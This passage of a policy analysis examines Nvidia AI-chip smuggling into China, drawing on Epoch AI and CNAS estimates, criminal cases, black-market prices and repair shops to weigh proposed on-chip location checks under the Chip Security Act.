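Nvidia has certainly lost ground in China. The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls. He was arguing for freer sales when he gave that figure. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those shares for the first half of 2026, using figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in those six months, down 44% from a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the same period of 2025.

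These figures are weak evidence about a mandate, though, because other causes explain the fall better. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists three: American restrictions on powerful chips, Beijing's promotion of domestic ones, and the approvals that Chinese companies need to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. The Associated Press reports that US controls held up sales of the H200, and that by the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) likewise attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance.

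The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that fear of backdoors does not deter them from using Nvidia chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models in China. A company that seriously feared a hidden off-switch would be unlikely to use those chips for its most valuable work, and if that fear were common, smugglers would struggle to find buyers. The distrust seems to come mostly from the Chinese state, which already had reasons to favour domestic suppliers. Location checks on legally exported H200s might give it another reason.

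Buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe matter more to the argument, because they can still choose freely. CSIS draws a parallel with defence, where Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because its software might give Washington control over the aircraft. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so the example shows that buyers have such worries, but not how many sales are lost because of them. CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit if customers come to see American chips as instruments of US regulation.

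For now, few of those customers have anywhere else to go. Transformer describes Chinese chips as far behind American ones in quality and scale, and the CAIS Action Fund says that China cannot meet world demand. AMD would have to follow the same American law. The commercial risk is therefore mostly in the future, and it grows as foreign chips improve. The tracking companies that wrote to Congress predict the opposite, that better verification will bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". They stand to sell the verification, so their forecast deserves the same skepticism as Nvidia's. Better evidence may come from the neoclouds that now have to install Fleet Intelligence. If distrust is as strong as the chipmakers say, some of these neoclouds should start ordering elsewhere or demand lower prices.

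### Whether the hardware deserves the confidence

The second argument against a mandate is that, although diversion is a problem, controls on the chips may not be able to stop it. The security specialist Chris Rohlf (2024) compares hardware-enabled mechanisms to digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to stop customers from copying films and games. He was writing about licences and limits on computation, which are more ambitious than location checks, but much of his reasoning applies to those too.

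Supporters often cite the iPhone, whose security module has held up fairly well. Rohlf doubts that we can learn much about export controls from its record, since a government that wants AI chips would invest far more in defeating the controls than anyone invests in unlocking a phone. It could buy many chips, search the firmware for errors and try to steal the source code. He concludes that officials should expect an adversary to find and use any weakness, so the mechanism would have to be close to perfect to be useful for long.

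Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warns in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that early confidence in on-chip controls can mislead policymakers, that the controls do not cover older chips, and that engineers cannot patch a flaw in silicon.

Trusting the checks too early would be most dangerous if officials accepted the supporters' trade argument and relaxed export limits. Suppose BIS allows 100,000 chips into a region without checks and smugglers divert 5% of them, or 5,000. Officials then introduce a check, expect diversion to fall to 1%, and allow 400,000 chips. If the check works, smugglers get 4,000. If they learn to defeat it and the rate stays at 5%, they get 20,000, four times as many as before. Officials might not notice for some time, because they could mistake forged replies for real ones. This is a reason to relax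 export limits slowly and to keep inspecting a sample of sites after the checks begin. The added loss comes from the extra exports, so it isn't a reason to forgo checks.

Older chips are a more temporary problem, because they make up a smaller share of the total as new chips with the mechanism enter service. If the total computing power of all AI chips ever sold doubled every year, those sold before a mandate would account for half the total after one year and an eighth after three. Rohlf argues that an adversary will use whatever is easiest to get, so there is "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism, but that seems too strong if the share of chips without it is shrinking.

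No American mandate will ever cover Chinese-made chips. As Huawei's products improve, Chinese companies gain less from smuggling American chips, so a location check can deny them less. A mandate is most useful while American chips keep a large lead, so how long Commerce takes to write its rules matters more than either side usually admits.

Heim's point about silicon may be the hardest for supporters to answer. Engineers can correct an error in firmware by issuing a new version, though Rohlf notes that patching is much harder when an adversary has the chips. A location scheme could fail any chip with outdated firmware, which would put pressure on owners who want to stay in good standing to update. But updating doesn't help if the error is in the circuits themselves. Every chip already made to that design would keep the error, and CSIS says that major changes to a chip usually take two to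 three years from concept through validation. Rohlf thinks the best a designer can hope for is that an attacker would have to work on each chip separately.

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure location check is useful as an early warning for BIS. This is a good argument for location checks as one source of information among several, but a weaker one for firmware licensing, whose main attraction is that a diverted chip would stop being useful without anyone having to find it.

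### Certified distributors and tracked shipments

Some critics would rather improve ordinary enforcement. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Barath Harithas, traces smuggled chips from purchase through customs and the port to transshipment in a third country. Harithas thinks evasion is more common than officials suspect, partly because smugglers combine several tactics.

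Harithas proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require shippers to use preapproved logistics companies. The seller would record the logistics company at the point of sale. Digital waybills would replace paper documents, which are easier to forge. If a shipment did not arrive within a set time, the logistics company would have to tell BIS, which could then make a spot check. He also recommends better data analysis and regional teams of BIS experts and local customs officials.

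This scheme would add nothing to the chip, so it creates no entry point for hackers and cannot fail because of a flaw in the silicon. It also tracks chips in transit, when they are crated and cannot respond to a ping. Its weakness is that tracking ends at delivery. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote one of the main studies of export verification, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally and then sends them on to China. The tracked shipment would reach that company on time, and BIS would receive no alert. Certification should make it harder for such companies to buy chips. It would help less if the allegations against people connected with Super Micro are true, because an established server builder would probably have qualified.

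The other CSIS paper recommends more BIS staff, attachés abroad, data-sharing with hubs such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, and closer checks on cloud customers. It supports voluntary verification, and would give buyers who accept it easier access to American chips. It rejects the idea that hardware can replace investigators, though few supporters of the Act claim that it can. But its proposals would require Congress to fund a much larger enforcement agency, while a location check would put most of the cost on companies.

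A government could sensibly track shipments until they arrive and then check the installed chips, since the two approaches cover different parts of a chip's life. The later versions of the Act already allow on-site audits. Whether checking installed chips is worth the risks depends on how many chips are diverted after delivery.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

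1. How many chips reach restricted users, and by which routes? A small flow might not justify a worldwide mandate.
2. What happens to chips after the first sale? Certified distributors help little if the trouble starts with the third or fourth owner.
3. Do restricted users need to move chips at all? A location check does nothing about a Chinese company that rents computing power from abroad.
4. Can anyone verify the location of a chip whose owner wants to hide it, without too many false alarms?
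5. Can a chip report truthfully on its use when its owner controls everything around it?
6. Can a licence check keep a diverted chip from working without giving attackers a kill switch?
7. How long have copy protection and game consoles, which also face hostile owners, withstood attack?
8. Can inspections and tamper-evident hardware catch what remote checks miss, at a cost that governments and owners would accept?

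## How many chips are diverted, and by which routes

Smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Criminal cases reveal more about the routes than the volume, and they suggest when a location check would have given a warning.

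### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Epoch estimated how many smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and how many reach buyers in China, since a smuggled chip has to do both. It counted only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch listed the cases of chip diversion in 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had alleged. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is higher because many of the chips are B200s, and Epoch's figures imply that one B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

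The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the twelve entries. The Megaspeed figure is based on a gap between two counts, not on a traced shipment. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Nvidia had found the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. If Megaspeed still has them all, the total for the twelve entries falls to 171,000 H100-equivalents. If, in addition, only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, it falls to about 100,000.

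Epoch therefore discounts the allegations before scaling them up for cases that nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

*total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate*

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, as did anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. With the midpoints of those ranges, the 282,000 falls to about 153,000. A detection rate of 25% then gives a total of about 610,000, while 10% gives 1.5 million and 80% gives 190,000. Epoch's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each unknown, produces a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate gives nearly the same range, so that rate must account for most of the spread.

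That detection rate is an educated guess. Epoch's median is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasons that smuggling through companies is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. This is sensible, but investigators are probably also more likely to catch a billion-dollar scheme than a small one. If so, they have found a larger share of the chips than of the schemes, and using a detection rate based on fraud would make the estimated total too high.

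At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the H20 was restricted and the Financial Times found one vendor that had sold almost $400 million of chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that end users obtain without a broker. This gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

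The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on diversion. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because five cases appear in both lists and both draw on some of the same newspaper investigations. Averaging also narrows the range, as Epoch acknowledges, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods have different sources of error. A reader who doubts that they do has reason to use the wider ranges. Epoch's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 also seems a little strong, since the range from its diversion method alone includes 180,000.

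### Earlier estimates and the growth since 2024

In late 2023 CNAS thought smuggling was still fairly small but expected larger operations to follow. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The CAIS Action Fund cites the same figure. CNAS simulated two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server builders or chipmakers and sending some of the chips on to China. The later allegations about Megaspeed fit the second route well.

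Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then projected CNAS's figure forward to 2025, and Epoch puts the combined total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch based its resale method largely on CNAS's. The three estimates agree partly because they share a method, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. In H100-equivalents, the estimate tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000, because smugglers switched to the faster Blackwell chips.

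### What customs and procurement records add

Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap would make sense if smugglers hid the goods from Malaysian officials, who were under American pressure to stop the smuggling, and declared them more honestly in China, where the trade was legal.

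If the missing $3.2 billion was all servers like those in the Super Micro case, a single transit country would account for about 180,000 H100-equivalents, equal to more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, though. The importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records where they went next, and goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in export statistics at all. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. The case for diversion is strongest if the two customs offices agree about unrestricted electronics and the gap opened only after the controls began. Adding the $3.2 billion to the totals from the criminal cases could count some servers twice.

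Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is fairly consistent with its wider work with customs records. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's stock, so smuggling would account for roughly a third of China's share.

C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and describes three pathways:

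- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled into larger contracts, through companies without credentials.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

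The first two amounts are tiny compared with the trade gap. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Those findings are better evidence of who buys the chips and which routes they take than of how many get through. The ownership findings on Megaspeed are a reason to investigate the company, but they don't establish that it diverted anything.

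### The criminal cases

American prosecutors have brought five federal cases over Nvidia equipment. EconoTimes reports that by 1 December 2026 the cases had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | A front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went to China | Willy Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty; Steven Chang is at large |
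| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | A group exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors had charged two more businessmen by that December |
| Florida and Alabama, filed in Tampa | A supposed property company bought GPUs destined for China | EconoTimes still reported this account as an allegation in December 2026 |
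| Thailand route | Three people sought millions of dollars of chips from a Californian company, to ship to China through Thailand | Charges |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Singapore | Three people were involved in fraud over $390 million of servers; another executive made questionable purchases of 917 servers | Charges in February 2025 and November 2026 |

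The Super Micro case is the largest. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers usually went through Taiwan to that company, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth left for China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. According to the indictment, most of the servers the company ordered went to China, but it does not give an exact figure for how much of the remaining $2 billion worth was sent there.

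Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted, that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made the buyer's data-centre capacity look large enough. The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Some of the same replicas reappeared that December for a Commerce Department inspection.

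Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), although EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The four counts include conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His plea makes the outline of the scheme more credible, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew. Super Micro faces no charges and says the defendants deceived it.

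Headline figures can far exceed the actual flow of chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department says the exports and attempted exports were worth at least $160 million, but prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of chips reached China, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Epoch counts 1,776 chips from this case, which is consistent with the lower figure at about $28,000 each. The two other businessmen charged ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

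The Florida and Alabama case is much smaller. Epoch lists 400 A100s, an older chip, equivalent to 126 H100s. Prosecutors say the buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. The Thailand case may involve even fewer diverted chips, or none, since the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses the defendants of seeking the chips to ship them illegally.

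The nine people indicted in Taiwan reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026, quoting Ars Technica). Prosecutors accuse the group of helping to forge documents that concealed the exports. The allegations are unproven, but if true, they mean that a chipmaker's own staff can be involved in smuggling.

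### What the cases have in common

The buyers on paper were front companies or companies that appeared legitimate. The goods often passed through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan. Relabelling also comes up repeatedly. In Houston, prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at an American warehouse with the name of a company that doesn't exist. The largest case allegedly depended on insiders, who could do things no outside broker could, such as getting a compliance hold lifted.

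In a Los Angeles case, the shipments carried labels for Malaysia or Singapore, and the paperwork appeared valid when they left because exports to those countries did not then require a licence. Such exports generally do now, so the routes that prosecutors describe from 2024 or 2025 may already be changing. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample because they include only schemes that somebody noticed. A smuggler who needed no insider and placed no suspicious orders would be less likely to appear in them.

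Epoch's list also gives a rough idea of gross margins, which determine how strong a deterrent has to be. One broker's chips were worth about $50 million at the server builder's prices and sold for $103 million. Another's were worth $180 million and sold for $230 million. If neither broker faced a penalty, a check that exposed deals before payment would have wiped out the first broker's profit by catching about half of the deals, and the second's by catching a little over a fifth. Transport costs and bribes would lower both thresholds. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls.

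### When a location check would have raised an alarm

In most of these cases the warning would have been a missing reply, not a reply from the wrong place.

Prosecutors say that the Super Micro servers were delivered to Southeast Asia and then sent on to China, so many were probably never switched on in Southeast Asia. A check would have revealed this only if the rules set a deadline for the first reply. With a deadline of 60 days after delivery, the servers that left in late April and early May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July at the latest, a month before the company's audit and five months before the government's inspection. But about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in servers allegedly went to China within those few weeks, so the check could have come too late for them and would mainly have protected later shipments.

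At the usual eight chips per server, the 2,107 servers that the auditors counted should have held almost 17,000 working chips. A replica server can carry the right sticker, but it has no chip key to sign a reply. The buyer could have explained the lack of replies by saying that the servers were in storage, as the replicas in the warehouse were meant to suggest. The rules would therefore need to limit how long chips may stay in storage, or let an inspector ask for some to be switched on.

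It also matters who receives the warning. If insiders at a server builder could get a compliance hold lifted, they might also have explained away a list of silent chips. In Taiwan, a check could have shown which of the 130 servers had gone silent, but some of the accused allegedly worked for the companies that would have seen the list first. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act allows for reports to the government, which would make a warning harder to suppress.

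A location check would be most useful in the Megaspeed case, because the dispute is about whether 50,000 particular chips are still in the company's buildings. If those chips had kept failing to respond to the check, Nvidia would have had a reason to stop selling to Megaspeed sooner.

In Gatekeeper, by contrast, a supplier in North Carolina sold the chips to a company in Texas. The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips, so chips sold for use inside the United States might not have had to report to anyone, and a missing report would then have raised no alarm. The same problem applies to the alleged purchases by Janford in Florida. To cover such cases, the bill would have to extend its checks to American buyers.

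Diverted chips can also go undetected in transit. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports the seizure of 72 servers in June 2026 (the figure is in Singapore dollars, about 13 million US dollars). The servers had been declared as "computer components" and were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure that October. Officials found both shipments while the servers were still in crates. Customs officers had legal grounds to act because Malaysia had introduced its own permit requirement for American AI chips in 2025.

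A server can also run in China without any outside connection. The check would then show only that the server had stopped replying or had missed the deadline for its first reply.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia previously said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. Jensen Huang abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. At the same hearing, Senator Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

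Nvidia may have complied with the law and still lost track of its chips. The reported gaps are in its efforts to find out where they went. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware before Nvidia cut it off in June 2025. Epoch also quotes an account in which a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff. The stated purpose of the visit was to make sure the equipment was properly installed, which need not involve asking who really owns it.

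On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance post that would report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Direct access to the board might make it harder for a sales executive to overrule the compliance officer. Prosecutors allege that compliance staff at Super Micro could be overruled in this way.

### Why the estimates may be too high

Huang's admission shows that smuggling happens, but not that it happens on the scale Epoch estimates. Huang believes that Megaspeed diverted nothing. If he is right, the largest uncertain entry in Epoch's list disappears. Epoch divides the number of chips on its list by the detection rate, so at a rate of 25%, each chip removed from the list lowers the total by four. Removing the roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents that remain for Megaspeed in the simplified calculation above would therefore lower the total by about 180,000.

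Some goods in the other cases never arrived, either because customs officers or investigators stopped them, as in much of Gatekeeper, or because the deal fell through. Epoch tries to exclude failed attempts, but court papers don't always separate them from completed shipments. For the Chinese market, CNAS calls the stock figures in online listings "patchy and likely unreliable".

Double-counting is a smaller risk. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, and some of those chips may have been in the Super Micro servers described in the indictment. Partly for this reason, Epoch leaves the report out of its diversion list. Epoch also notes that Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro case appear to be different companies.

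The estimates may also be too low, because investigations can take a long time to become public and end users who arrange their own imports leave little trace in the grey market. Epoch's figures also stop at the end of 2025. The Taiwanese indictment, the newest Singapore charges and the Malaysian seizures all came after Epoch published its estimate. Investigators are still finding cases, but it is unclear from these whether smuggling grew or enforcement improved.

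### Data that would narrow the range

The detection rate is the most useful thing to measure, and serial numbers would make this possible. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that the server had originally gone to Malaysia. A server builder can evidently trace at least some machines back to the first sale. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 200 restricted servers in China and found that 50 came from cases they already knew about. The detection rate would be about 25%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. That would narrow the range in the simplified calculation from 190,000–1.5 million to about 490,000–790,000. The sample would have to come from many sellers, because one big dealer might have bought everything from a single known scheme.

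BIS could also estimate diversion by checking exported servers at random. If it picked 300 and found 15 missing, the share missing among all exported servers would probably be between 3% and 8%. Inspections based on suspicion are better at catching smugglers, but they can't produce such an estimate. Nvidia's data on silent chips at neoclouds would also help if the company published them.

CNAS recommends that BIS require companies to notify it when they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Investigators could then check what they find against a list of these transactions. CNAS also wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on smuggling, and it supports rewards for whistleblowers, who might expose schemes that leave no trace in public records.

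Evidence from finished AI models is harder to use because it suggests which chips a company used, but not how it got access to them. Researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

The two entries that dominate Epoch's list may become clearer sooner. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported the hardware it imported, and the firm has announced an audit to account for all the restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An independent count by serial number could confirm up to 111,000 H100-equivalents or remove them from the list. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and evidence in his case could establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

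## What happens to chips after the first sale

Inside China, dealers and brokers handle most smuggled chips, and many sell them openly. Trading and repairing restricted chips is legal there, so a chip can change hands several times and stay in use for years. A check that applied only to future exports would miss the chips already there. How long that gap matters depends on how fast newer chips outnumber them.

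### Who sells, and in what quantities

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among sellers who gave a stock figure, those offering whole servers claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs, and those offering loose cards claimed about 400. These claims came to around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. That total may be too high, because two brokers can list the same shipment and dealers can advertise chips they haven't bought yet.

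Newspaper reporters who contacted sellers in the summer of 2024 found many smaller businesses. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, many with a few dozen chips a month, and one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Much larger deals went through brokers. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance maker's $120 million order for 300 servers, or 2,400 H100s. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of sales in about three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 24,000 chips, just over half of them B200s.

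Reporters have had little trouble finding the trade. Gamers Nexus, a video channel that reviews computer hardware, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan interviewing middlemen, users and repairers. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), several of them use the same idiom for turning a blind eye, "open one eye, close one eye". Each contact introduced the team to the next, so the interviews show how the trade works but not how large it is. Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Washington Post found Nvidia chips on sale at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, a few miles from where President Trump had met Xi Jinping the week before.

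### Prices in 2026

Three reports trace the price of a B300 server. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* is a Reuters story carried by The Standard. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* is a Tom's Hardware summary of Financial Times reporting. The third is Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

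| Date | Price in China | US price | China price ÷ US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

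The ratio rose over the whole year, but the rise between April and June is uncertain because the June ratio would be 2.0 at April's US price.

The higher these premiums are, the stronger a deterrent has to be. In late 2025, a check that exposed one deal in eight before payment would have wiped out the expected profit of a smuggler who paid the US price and faced no penalty. At resale prices five to six times the US price, the check would have to expose more than 80% of deals. Those prices probably overstate what smugglers now earn, since some of the gain goes to dealers who bought earlier and the highest asking prices may find few buyers. A Shenzhen reseller said that B300 servers had sold out and that customers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, summarising the South China Morning Post).

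The price rise is also good evidence that enforcement has cut supply. Reuters' sources said the shortage began with the Super Micro prosecution in March. Chinese customs also contributed to the rise by blocking the H200s that Washington had approved, as did fast-growing demand from Chinese AI companies. Most of the rise came before Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds, so December's level is the right baseline for measuring that policy's effect on prices.

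GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported that renting banned Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States in 2024. By June 2026, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. B300 rents in China rose by almost 10% from mid-November, when the US remote-access rule came in, to early December. 方 reports that the American rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

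### The repair trade

Nvidia does not service restricted chips in China, so independent workshops do. About a dozen specialist firms offered repairs by July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One fixed up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could handle 200 a month. Their customers had run some H100s and A100s around the clock for years. The firms' rule of thumb was that a GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

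The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. Spread over two to five years, that is $280 to $1,400 a year, or about 1% to 5% of the price of a $30,000 chip. If all dozen firms could repair as many chips as those two do on average, they would repair about 50,000 a year, enough to keep 100,000 to 250,000 in service. That estimate is probably too high for mid-2025, because firms that tell reporters their volume are likely to be among the larger ones. But it suggests that repair firms could keep a good part of the smuggled chips working.

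The workshops also move parts between boards. Gamers Nexus met repairers who salvage components from dead boards and rebuild graphics cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. This is ordinary repair work, but it can make a list that identifies chips by board or server serial number wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. A chip key is more durable because it is inside the processor and moves with it.

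Repairs would also add to false alarms. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years and is out of service for a month each time, between 2% and 4% of chips are offline at any moment for repairs alone. Newer, properly maintained chips should be offline less. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, and the record then has to show that the old chip is permanently out of service.

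### Lawful resale and diversion

Many of the Nvidia chips in China arrived legally. Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the United States restricted it. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the first limits, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that it sold about 237,000 of them in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. Used A100s at a Shenzhen stall are therefore weak evidence of smuggling. A B300 is much stronger evidence, because the controls already covered that chip when Nvidia began shipping it in September 2025.

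Outside China, the secondary market has grown since the remote-access rule. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Selling them to an American cloud company would be lawful. But the rule has left owners elsewhere in Asia with surplus chips while prices inside China have risen sharply, so anyone willing to divert them there can profit.

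Whether a sale is lawful can depend on facts that earlier sellers never learn. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 800 H100s in 2024 and sells them in 2027 to a broker in Singapore. The broker sells 300 to a university in Jakarta and 500 to a trader in Dubai, who resells them in lots of 50 to ten buyers he knows only by email. One buyer is acting for a company in Hangzhou, and 50 of the chips end up in China. The cloud company and the broker may still have broken no rule if they got the licences their own sales needed and had no reason for suspicion.

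Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reports an offer of such servers to Russian buyers. A location check would not necessarily catch a deal like this before the chips moved, because it would only confirm that they were in Malaysia.

Ownership records also become less accurate with each sale. If sellers pass on a correct record 90% of the time, the record is still right for 66% of chips after four sales. If they do so 70% of the time, it is right for 24%. CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS of ownership transfers, which a chip registry could store. This would help track sales by honest sellers, but smugglers would have no reason to report theirs.

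### Checks on chips already sold

Millions of AI chips have already been sold without a mandatory location check. Epoch AI's production estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024, plus about 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023. Prototypes have shown that the H100 can run a location check with new software. Adding such a check to the A100 is harder because the H100 was the first Nvidia GPU to support remote attestation.

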